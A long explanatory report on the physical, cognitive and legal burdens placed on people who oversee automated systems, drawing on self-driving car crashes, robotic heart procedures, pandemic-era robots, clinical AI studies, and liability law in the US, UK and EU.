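The best arrangement in this example is to alert the driver and have the car stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond in time. This would lead to about 1 crash if 2 percent of drivers respond late, and fewer than 2 if 25 percent do. The automatic stop helps so much because safety no longer depends on every driver being quick. It would help less if many late drivers grabbed the wheel instead of letting the car finish stopping.

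These calculations count crashes regardless of who is hurt. A driver who takes over badly may injure a child in the back seat or a family in another car. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, while the operator behind the wheel was unhurt. Passengers face much the same physical danger as the driver but can't do anything about it, so the driver's special burden in a handover is mainly the duty to act and the blame for failing.

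Professional test drivers, by contrast, are in the car only to supervise it. Waymo says it will continue testing on freeways with "trained autonomous specialists", its name for these employees, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). California's restriction forbids the company to test there without them. If the state lifted it, the cars could make these trips empty, so requiring human control on them endangers someone who would not otherwise need to be in the car.

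The requirement is easy to defend while the cars still have trouble with construction zones. An alert specialist can brake before the car reaches the cones and, unlike the road workers, has a seat belt and airbags. But the specialist's risk adds up over a year of shifts, as the ship surveyor's does, and the case for accepting it will weaken if the software improves so much that specialists rarely have to intervene.

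## Clinical work: radiation, infection and the strain of checking

Most medical AI can injure patients but not the clinicians who supervise it. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* (Yin and Ho, 2026) describes ViNet, software that examines MRI scans to judge whether a bladder tumour has grown into the muscle of the bladder wall. If it has, surgeons often remove the bladder. If a radiologist overlooks the software's mistake, the patient may lose their bladder or a chance of a cure, but the radiologist, working at a screen, is in no physical danger. The second premise of the argument about human control therefore fails in such work, because the most serious step happens where the overseer is safe.

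A check that puts the checker in so little danger is easy to justify while the software is unreliable. Given one patient whose cancer had reached the muscle and one whose cancer had not, ViNet would pick out the first about 87 percent of the time at the hospital where its developers trained it, but only 75 percent at two others. Yin and Ho graded 52 studies of AI for bladder cancer, and none was a randomised trial.

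Clinicians face physical danger when they work close to an X-ray beam or an infectious patient. Checking a machine's work all day may also exhaust them, even if they do it remotely.

### Scattered X-rays

In percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), a cardiologist opens a narrowed heart artery by passing a thin wire through a blood vessel in the wrist or groin and sliding a balloon or a stent (a small mesh tube) along it. The cardiologist steers by live X-ray images, normally standing beside the patient with both hands on the equipment.

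Most of the radiation that reaches staff is scatter from the patient's body, according to Radiologica's *Fluoroscopic doses*. Bay, Seiffert and Brunner (2026) note in *Robotic-assisted percutaneous coronary intervention* that researchers have linked long-term exposure to cancer and cataracts. Lead aprons block much of the scatter, but wearing one for hours contributes to muscle and joint problems.

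Scatter weakens with the square of the distance from its source. If the patient were a single point, a doctor who moved from 0.5 metres away to 2 metres away would cut the dose by a factor of (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 16, or about 94 percent. The rule is only approximate near the table, because the scatter comes from a broad area of the patient's body, but stepping back from 0.5 metres to 1 metre would still cut the dose to roughly a quarter. Screens and curtains around the table can stop more than 90 percent of the scatter, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *10 Pearls*.

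### Robots that treat heart arteries

A cardiologist who holds the wire cannot step back from the radiation, so engineers built a robotic arm that moves the wire, balloon and stent at the table. The cardiologist controls it from a shielded cockpit.

In the PRECISE trial, doctors used an early robot, the CorPath 200, on 164 patients, most of whom had simple blockages. They succeeded in 97.6 percent of cases, and the operator's radiation exposure fell by 95.2 percent, according to Mahmud and colleagues (2025) in *Robotic-Assisted Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*. The trial ran at nine sites and had no group of patients treated by hand, as Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *Robotic Angioplasty Achieves 97.6 Percent Clinical Success Rate* (2013) reports. *Robot-Assisted Cardiovascular Interventions* (2025) explains that the radiation figure compares the cockpit with the usual position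 at the table. It is good evidence that little radiation reaches the cockpit, but it does not show how much reached anyone else in the room.

Later studies compared robotic procedures with manual ones. *Operator radiation burden and periprocedural outcomes in robotic-assisted versus manual percutaneous coronary intervention* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 studies covering 2,950 patients. In the five that measured the operator's dose, robots reduced it by an average of 30 microsieverts (µSv, thousandths of a millisievert) per procedure, though the size of the reduction varied widely. In the only randomised trial among the 11, with 152 patients, the operator's dose averaged 0.15 µSv with the robot and 54 µSv without it.

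A smaller randomised trial in Germany found a more modest benefit. *Robotic versus Manual PCI in Complex Coronary Lesions* (Hofmann, Dörr and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66 of its patients, all with complex blockages. Average exposure at the operator's chest fell from 9.5 µSv in manual procedures to 3.0 µSv in robotic ones, and at the left hand from 13.9 to 2.8 µSv. Robotic procedures took an average of 47 minutes and manual ones 38. Xin and colleagues also found that robots added about 10 minutes. Practice may reduce the delay, since Bay and colleagues cite evidence that doctors work as fast with the robot as by hand after about 50 cases.

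These doses are small, but a cardiologist may receive them thousands of times. In a study of another robot, the R-One, researchers put a lead apron and radiation sensors on a pole where the doctor would have stood. Under the apron, the sensors recorded 3.2 µSv per procedure, compared with 0.2 µSv for the doctor at the controls. A cardiologist who did 300 procedures a year (an invented figure) would avoid about 0.9 mSv annually. If the avoided dose would have reached the whole body, the NRC's cancer estimate implies the robot would lower the doctor's chance of fatal cancer by about 4.5 in 100,000 for each year of work, or 1.4 in 1,000 over thirty years. The calculation leaves out the extra dose to the head and hands, which the apron does not cover.

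### Protection without leaving the table

Better shielding can achieve much of the same benefit while the doctor stays at the bedside. *Features and Limitations of Robotically Assisted Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (Wagener, Onuma and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison of 336 procedures at one centre. The typical dose to the doctor's head was 14.9 µSv with an ordinary lead apron, 0.5 µSv with a lead suit hung from a frame that bears its weight, and 0.1 µSv with both the suspended suit and a robot. The suit alone achieved about 97 percent of the total reduction.

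Being present usually means being exposed in bomb disposal, but in a heart clinic a good enough shield can let staff stay in the room without exposure. Hospitals can also use less radiation. *Radiation-Free Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (2025) describes a study in which taking fewer images per second and fewer high-quality recordings reduced total radiation by 80 percent without significantly worse results. Using less radiation protects the patient and everyone in the room, whereas a cockpit protects only the person inside it. Bay and colleagues say that suspended and cabin-style shields are not yet used everywhere, so many clinicians still depend on aprons.

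### The assistant who stays behind

Even when a robot is used, somebody has to stay in the room to insert the first tube by hand, load each wire and stent into the robot, and be ready if the patient suddenly deteriorates. At Bern University Hospital, this person was a specially trained technician, according to *Robotic-assisted percutaneous coronary intervention* (Häner, Räber and colleagues, 2023), which describes the first 21 patients treated with such a robot in Switzerland. The hospital had expected to need fewer staff, but it still needed a nurse to fetch equipment and give medication, as well as the technician.

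The assisting technician may even receive more radiation than before. In a manual procedure, the cardiologist's body and apron shield the assistant from some of the scatter, but the assistant loses that protection when the cardiologist moves to the cockpit. Häner and colleagues were unsure whether assistants' doses rise, and cited one study that found no significant increase. In the German trial, assistants' doses were somewhat lower with the robot, but the difference could have been due to chance.

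The evidence therefore gives little reason to think that robots simply transfer the doctor's dose to the assistant. In the German trial, the two people's combined chest dose would have risen only if the assistant had received at least 6.5 µSv more per procedure. But a small increase could matter to a technician who assisted several cardiologists and attended more procedures than any of them. In Bern, four technicians shared the work of assisting one doctor, which spread the exposure.

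Reports also conflict on whether robots lengthen X-ray time. Xin and colleagues found it about 6 minutes shorter on average with robots, while Bay and colleagues cite a four-centre analysis in which it rose from 14.4 to 20.4 minutes. Total radiation per patient was similar in that analysis, so the assistants' exposure probably did not rise in proportion to the time.

Some precautions are simple. Häner and colleagues recommend keeping X-rays to a minimum while the assistant loads the robot, having the assistant step away between tasks, and placing a lead screen where the cardiologist would have stood.

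### Why people stay at the table

People remain at the bedside mostly because the robots are limited. Bay and colleagues report that in a recent study at several hospitals, 46 of 231 blockages (19.9 percent) needed some manual help or a complete switch to manual treatment. Hard, calcified blockages and those where an artery branches were among the most likely to need it. Robots can move only one wire and one balloon or stent at a time, and some instruments do not fit them. Most also let the doctor feel little or nothing when a wire meets resistance.

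The Bern team completed four of its 21 procedures by hand. It switched once after a software error and another time after blood flow slowed while staff were changing equipment. An unexpected switch can be urgent, so a doctor may not get the full benefit of the cockpit. Cleveland Clinic reports that one of its cardiologists may wear a lead apron in the cockpit throughout a complex case, ready to return to the table. The cardiologist then still bears the apron's weight, even though the cockpit walls stop the radiation.

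The robot used in Bern could already make some wire movements automatically. Bay and colleagues describe a randomised study of 50 blockages in which this software shortened procedures but did not change patients' results. The software did not free the assistant. To do that, Häner and colleagues want robots that load their own wires and stents. This form of autonomy would leave every medical decision with the cardiologist.

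Commercial problems have since taken away some of the protection that robots offered. Hübner and Dabrowski reported for Reuters that in 2023 Siemens Healthineers closed its heart-robot business, which had made the robots used in PRECISE and in Bern, and wrote off €329 million. The company said the robots were used less than it had expected. Bay and colleagues blame high costs, a lack of dedicated insurance payments and the technical limits. Their review lists two remaining suppliers of heart-artery robots, Robocath of France and Beijing WeMed. The American company Stereotaxis completed its purchase of Robocath on 9 July 2026 (Stereotaxis, 2026).

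### Infection

The World Health Organization estimated that about 115,500 health and care workers died of COVID-19 from January 2020 to May 2021, with a range of 80,000 to 180,000. The estimate includes workers who caught the disease at home or elsewhere, so it does not measure deaths caused by work, but it shows how many workers a pandemic can kill before most of them can get a vaccine.

Some of the most critical steps in treating these patients are also dangerous to the staff. A clinician who puts a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe has to lean over the open mouth, and a mistake can quickly kill the patient. In a 2012 review of research from the SARS outbreak, Tran, Cimon and colleagues found that health workers who did this procedure had about 6.6 times the odds of infection of those who did not. The underlying studies were weak, partly because the same workers probably spent more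 time near the sickest patients. But the second premise clearly holds here, because the most critical step exposes the clinician to the patient's breath.

Staff also had to enter the room for less delicate tasks, and had to put on protective clothing even to change a setting on a ventilator, the machine that breathes for a patient. A team at Johns Hopkins University built a small robot that presses the ventilator's touchscreen while a therapist controls it from a tablet outside. *Telerobotic Operation of Intensive Care Unit Ventilators* (Vagvolgyi et al., 2021) reports that in a preliminary test in a simulated ward, the average time for a typical adjustment fell from 271 seconds to 109, including the time spent on protective clothing. The test did not measure infections, and nurses still have to enter the room to turn patients and clear their airways.

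The main obstacle to adjusting ventilators remotely was that hospitals owned huge numbers of ventilators that nobody could control from outside the room. Regulation was a smaller obstacle. American manufacturers normally need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making significant changes to such a device. In March 2020 the FDA relaxed this requirement for the emergency and specifically mentioned remote adjustment as a way to spare staff unnecessary exposure. Clinicians still controlled the settings, so relaxing the requirement did not give the ventilators any more autonomy.

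Swabbing for the virus also brings a health worker close to a patient's face. In September 2020, hospitals in Singapore and the company Biobot Surgical unveiled SwabBot, a robot that takes a sample from the nose in about 20 seconds. The patient starts the robot and can stop it by moving their head back. This keeps a person in control without exposing anyone else, because that person is the patient, who may already be infected.

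Wagener and colleagues mention a report of doctors also using a robot for heart arteries to keep themselves and other staff further from a patient with COVID-19. The assistant still had to come to the table to load the robot, and an infected patient's breath may linger in the room after the assistant steps back.

### The work of checking

Checking AI output can cause a different kind of harm. Barish, Auerbach and Ranji (2026), in *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, advise hospital doctors who consult a chatbot about a difficult case to think through the diagnosis first, then write a summary for the software, check its claims against a trusted reference and spend 60 seconds comparing its answer with their own. The mental work "does not vanish; it shifts", they write, and the doctor remains responsible for the decision. If all this took five minutes, doing it for six patients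 would take a doctor half an hour a day. That may be worthwhile for a puzzling illness, but it would be hard to sustain for every routine case.

Software that issues warnings creates another burden. Suppose a program looks for a complication that affects 1 in 100 patients, catches 90 percent of cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients, it would issue 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones. When 11 out of 12 warnings are false, clinicians may start to dismiss them without looking, which is known as alert fatigue. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of those decisions were probably right, but the habit of overriding alerts makes it easier to miss an important one.

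Evidence on whether AI adds to clinicians' strain is mixed. In a survey of 6,726 Chinese radiologists, published in 2024, 40.9 percent of those who regularly used AI had symptoms of burnout, compared with 38.6 percent of the others. The difference is small, and AI may not be the cause, since busy hospitals may be both more stressful and quicker to buy AI.

Workload results from randomised trials are more favourable, at least where the AI takes over part of the job. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, software sorted breast scans by risk so that most needed one radiologist instead of two. In results published in 2025, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. Follow-up results in January 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. The trial counted readings but did not measure how tired they left radiologists. If software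 removes most of the easy scans, an hour of reading could become more demanding even as the number of scans falls.

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, have saved time less consistently. In a trial of 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 2025, doctors using one product spent 9.5 percent less time on each note than doctors without a scribe, but a second product made no significant difference. Doctors have to read and correct the drafts, which takes up some of the time saved.

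Working with AI may also weaken doctors' skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. Bainbridge's account of automation would predict such a fall, but the study was not randomised, and changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of it.

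A clinician who misses a machine's error may also have to live with having harmed a patient. The physician Albert Wu introduced the term "second victim" in 2000 for clinicians traumatised by their own mistakes, who may feel guilty, sleep badly or lose confidence. AI could spare some clinicians this distress by catching their errors, but it could make the distress worse for a doctor who overrode a correct warning, since the record would show that the software had been right. Legal liability may add to it.

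### How autonomous surgical robots are

Most surgical robots carry out a surgeon's movements and have little autonomy. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Audrey Lee and colleagues (2024) graded the 49 robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023 on a scale from level 1, where the robot only assists, to level 5, where it operates with full autonomy. About 86 percent were at level 1. Another 8 percent reached level 3, the highest level found, at which a robot can propose a plan and carry it out once the surgeon has approved it.

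In July 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins reported that its research robot had carried out a key part of gallbladder removal on eight organs from dead pigs without a surgeon controlling it. The robot clipped and cut the vessels correctly every time, fixing its own mistakes along the way, but took longer than an expert surgeon. Operating on a living patient would be harder because the organs move with each breath and may bleed.

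The FDA clears each device for particular uses and does not publish a general list of steps that only a surgeon may perform, so the division of labour depends on the robot. With some bone-cutting robots, the surgeon approves the plan and exposes the joint, and the robot then cuts the bone by itself while the surgeon watches and can stop it.

These requirements seldom put the surgeon in bodily danger. With many robots that copy a surgeon's movements, the surgeon already sits at a console a few metres from the patient, and signal delay matters little at that distance. An assistant still stands at the table to change instruments, and staff have to be ready to operate by hand if the robot fails or the patient bleeds, so none of them could leave even if the robot chose where to cut.

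## Blame and legal liability as a harm to the overseer

Blame is a separate hazard from physical injury because it comes with the overseer's role. An overseer protected from radiation by a lead screen can still be sued. After an accident, courts, employers and journalists look for whoever was supposed to prevent it, even if that person was in another building. The overseer may lose a licence, have to pay damages or even go to prison.

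Moving overseers out of physical danger can increase their exposure to blame. Suppose each car in a self-driving test fleet has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal crash per year (an invented figure), and a safety driver who used to ride in one car now monitors ten from a control room. The driver can no longer die in a crash, but the yearly chance of being held responsible for one rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

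Fear of blame can also harm overseers when nothing has gone wrong. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52 percent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

### The moral crumple zone

The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an accident in a similar way, even if the operator had little control over what the machine did. This protects the technology's reputation but harms the operator.

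Elish developed the idea mainly from two accidents. The first was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The coverage gave less attention to the designers who had left out the gauge and the managers who had put up with clogged filters for weeks.

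Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The nose eventually rose so steeply that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but it had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

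Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if, when it reaches its limits, it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly, which leaves the pilot as the only component that could have malfunctioned.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and press reports blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the software fault, and because the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. Operators are therefore more likely to become crumple zones when an accident makes news at once and they seem, in hindsight,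 to have had a chance to stop it.

These cases are good evidence that such blame happens, but not of how often. Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate the concept and read them largely through American news coverage. She says her subject is public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The operators and pilots also made real mistakes, so the complaint is about how much of the blame they received. To measure how common the problem is, researchers would have to compare the early blame with investigators' later findings in a representative sample of accidents.

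### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. According to Elish, the city's police chief told a reporter soon afterwards that Uber would probably not be at fault but that the driver could face charges.

In November 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. The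 software determined that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. The car alerted Vasquez 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving the car. That left Vasquez as the only protection in an emergency, and she was looking down. Her phone was streaming a television talent show, although her defence disputed that she was watching it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

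The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, poor supervision of its drivers, and lack of adequate protection against the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that usually works. Months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely checked the footage.

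In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez is therefore only partly a moral crumple zone, because she had a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road. But Uber had asked her to stay alert for a rare event, alone and at night. Bainbridge had described sustaining that kind of attention for more than about half an hour as close to impossible. The NTSB spread responsibility among several parties, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

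### The Miami verdict against Tesla

A jury in Miami divided the blame for another death between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a level 2 system that he was supposed to supervise throughout. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

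The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) records facts that count against both sides. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. He admitted that watching for stop signs was his job and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At his speed, covering that distance would have taken about 11 seconds.

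The car had detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot disengaged 1.65 seconds before the impact with only a visual alert. Drivers in experiments typically need longer than that to begin taking over. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was for highways, but Tesla let drivers turn on Autopilot on country roads like this one. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had accumulated 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disables Autopilot because the driver is inattentive. He often got it back by pulling over, shifting into park and driving on.

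Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. That defence had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). In the Miami case, the victims were bystanders. Judge Beth Bloom ruled before the trial that McGee's admissions did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025).

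In August 2025 the jury found McGee, the overseer, 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The award against Tesla came to $243 million mainly because $200 million of it was punitive damages, for conduct the jurors thought bad enough to punish. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims.

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, still listed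 the appeal as pending.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies make the best case for blaming the driver. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they argue that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented such reckless driving. The victims' lawyers said Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that drivers were watching, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber and its allies reply that these features were not standard at the time, and that the last could make cars brake for nonexistent hazards. They also warn that manufacturers who face huge verdicts may stop offering new safety features.

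The argument is fairly strong for braking, since needless braking can cause a rear-end crash, but weaker for the other two features. Tesla had written that Autosteer was for highways, and its records showed that McGee kept ignoring the warnings. Restricting where he could use the system, or withdrawing it for longer after so many strikeouts, would not have required the car to recognise any new kind of hazard.

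Few courts will consider such questions, because most cases end before a verdict. Tesla settled another suit over an Autopilot death in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue that doctors may come to absorb unwanted legal liability as a heat sink draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Their argument is mainly about England and has four steps.

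1. Most medical AI recommends a decision, such as starting a diabetic patient on insulin, and a clinician accepts or replaces it. Developers favour this arrangement because software that supports a decision reaches the market faster and more cheaply than software that makes a diagnosis. Guidance from NHS England also requires a health professional to take the final decision.
2. The clinician often cannot judge the recommendation properly. They may not know, for example, that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups. It may also make them doubt a sound judgement of their own.
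3. If the patient comes to harm, the clinician is the easiest person to sue. A patient who sues the developer has to find and prove a defect in opaque software. The relevant English law dates from 1987 and does not appear to treat software supplied on its own as a product at all.
4. The clinician cannot easily pass the liability on. They can ask the developer to contribute, but would have to prove that the developer was liable too, and the contract may rule out such claims.

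The third step needs qualifying, because employers usually pay the damages. Hospitals in England are liable for their employees' negligence, and a state scheme covers the cost. But as Lawton and colleagues point out, the hospital's liability depends on a finding that the clinician was at fault. Even a clinician who pays no damages may face a disciplinary hearing and a damaged reputation.

Lawton and colleagues expect some clinicians to respond to the risk of liability by switching the software off, which would deprive patients of any benefit. One remedy they discuss is insurance that pools the risk between clinicians and developers. They also suggest that, instead of recommending insulin, the software could predict how the patient would fare on each treatment, and the doctor and patient could then decide together. They think clinicians would be more comfortable accepting liability for a decision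 that they understood and had really made.

This is a legal argument about what could happen, not a study of cases. Very few malpractice cases about AI have reached a judgment, so researchers have turned to experiments with mock jurors.

### What mock jurors hold against radiologists

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest, then decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five versions of the case. One version did not mention AI. In the others, AI had either found the problem or missed it too, and some of these versions also included how often the AI made mistakes.

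| What jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI in the case) | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and how often it wrongly clears a scan | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The results support only part of Lawton and colleagues' argument. Jurors were slightly more lenient toward a radiologist who missed a bleed along with the AI than toward one who missed it working without AI, though the difference could be due to chance. If jurors made radiologists absorb the blame for AI errors, they should have been harsher on the one who used it. They did assign extra blame to a radiologist who overruled software that turned out to be right. When the AI had made the same mistake, half the jurors still held the radiologist liable. Unlike the Miami jury, which divided fault between McGee and Tesla, these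 jurors were not asked to divide it between the radiologist and the developer.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers tested a possible defence. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75 percent found that the radiologist had failed in their duty to the patient if the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53 percent if the radiologist had looked both before and after it.

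The second reading helped the radiologist's defence even though the patient suffered the same harm. It also takes time, so requiring it for every scan would add to radiologists' workload and lose the hospital some of the software's benefit. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the problem.

Similar attitudes appear outside the United States. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, surveyed 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on chemotherapy dose, then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1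 to 7.

When the AI advised the standard dose, Americans gave doctors who accepted the advice an average rating of 5.45 and doctors who rejected it 4.74. German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI advised an unusual dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting it similarly. Doctors seem to be in the weakest position when they go against both the software and ordinary practice. The differences are modest, and even the lowest-rated decision scored above the midpoint of the scale. The study also used only one story and collected its answers in 2023 and 2024, and people have become much more used to AI since then.

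Together, the experiments suggest that liability encourages clinicians to agree with the software. This is a serious problem for human oversight, because an overseer who never disagrees prevents no errors. Patients may also be harmed. In the earlier invented example of software that issued 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones per 1,000 patients, a doctor afraid to overrule it would order 99 unnecessary follow-ups. Telling jurors how often the software is wrong made them more lenient in the 2025 experiment, and may be the easiest remedy.

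### Laws that protect the overseer

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects drivers by creating the legal role of "user-in-charge" for a person who sits where they could control an authorised self-driving car but is not driving it. While the car drives itself, this person commits no offence if it speeds, runs a red light or drives dangerously. A government-authorised organisation, normally the manufacturer, is responsible to the regulator for how the car drives. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

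The immunity does not cover duties unrelated to steering or braking, such as insuring the car, parking it legally and staying fit to drive. It also ends if the car asks the user to take over and they have not done so by the end of the transition period. Some people are much slower than average to take over, so if the period is too short, they will lose their immunity before they are ready to drive.

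The Act would not have helped McGee, because it protects users only if the government has authorised the car as safe without a human monitoring it, which excludes level 2 systems. But it makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself, which could prevent some of the misunderstandings that lead drivers to look away. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

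The European Union's AI Act instead regulates the conditions in which overseers work. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The developer must design the system so that these people can stop it, understand its limits and avoid trusting it too much. These duties, like others in the Act, have been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest.

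These duties fall on organisations, so an employed nurse or technician does not become personally liable under the Act for overseeing badly. But a doctor who buys such a system for their own practice could count as the organisation. The Act gives overseers no immunity from negligence claims or prosecution, but it could help them defend themselves. For example, a radiologist whose hospital provided no training could point to the hospital's breach.

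A separate EU directive on defective products addresses Lawton and colleagues' third step. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If suing developers becomes easier, patients will have less reason to focus their claims on the clinician. The directive does not change the law in England.

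Some manufacturers have accepted liability voluntarily. Volvo promised in 2015 to accept it for its cars in self-driving mode, and Mercedes made the same promise for its level 3 system. In medicine, the American company Digital Diagnostics takes responsibility for how well its software detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking the result, and carries malpractice insurance for it. All three promises cover systems that nobody has to supervise from moment to moment. A manufacturer has less reason to make such a promise when it can point to a human who was supposed to catch the error. A promise to pay damages also does not protect anyone from prosecution.

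### Careless overseers

There is a good argument for holding overseers liable, because the threat of punishment gives them a reason to put their phones away and some of them deserve blame. McGee knew that he could not rely on his car to stop for signs, and its warnings had already interrupted him many times. A rule that excused him completely would have let other drivers ignore their own cars' warnings without being held liable.

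Liability can make people more careful only about things they can affect. Suppose a machine fails dangerously 100 times and an attentive overseer could prevent 30 of the accidents. The threat of blame for those 30 gives the overseer a reason to pay attention. Blame for the other 70 cannot prevent any of them, and it may drive good people out of the job or lead them to stop the machine needlessly. It also shifts responsibility away from the manufacturer for accidents that only a better design could have prevented.

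A 2014 EU aviation regulation defines a principle called "just culture", under which pilots and other front-line staff should not be punished for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience. Gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. One purpose is to encourage staff to report errors that they would hide if reporting could end their careers.

A fair test would match a person's liability to the time, information and power they really had.

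| Overseer | Time to act | Information | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island operators | Minutes at first, then hours | Misleading instruments | Control of the pumps |
| Flight 447 pilots | About four minutes | Failed speed readings and confusing warnings | Control of the aircraft |
| Vasquez | Probably enough, if watching | The view ahead, but almost no warning from the car | Brakes and steering |
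| McGee | About 11 seconds, if watching | A clear view of the junction | Brakes and steering |
| Radiologist using AI | Depends on the workload | The scan, but often not the AI's error rate | The final decision |

Almost everyone in the table had the power to act, but they differed more in what they knew. That power may be why blaming them seems natural. The case for blame is weakest for the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments misled them, and strongest for McGee, who only had to look up. Vasquez also had a chance to prevent the crash, but her employer had made it harder for her to stay alert.

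The same test applies to companies, which often have far more time to act than the overseer. McGee had seconds to notice the junction, while Tesla had three months of records of his inattention. Uber had months to reconsider leaving drivers alone in the car. If liability followed the opportunity to prevent harm, both companies would bear a substantial share, and the drivers would still bear some.

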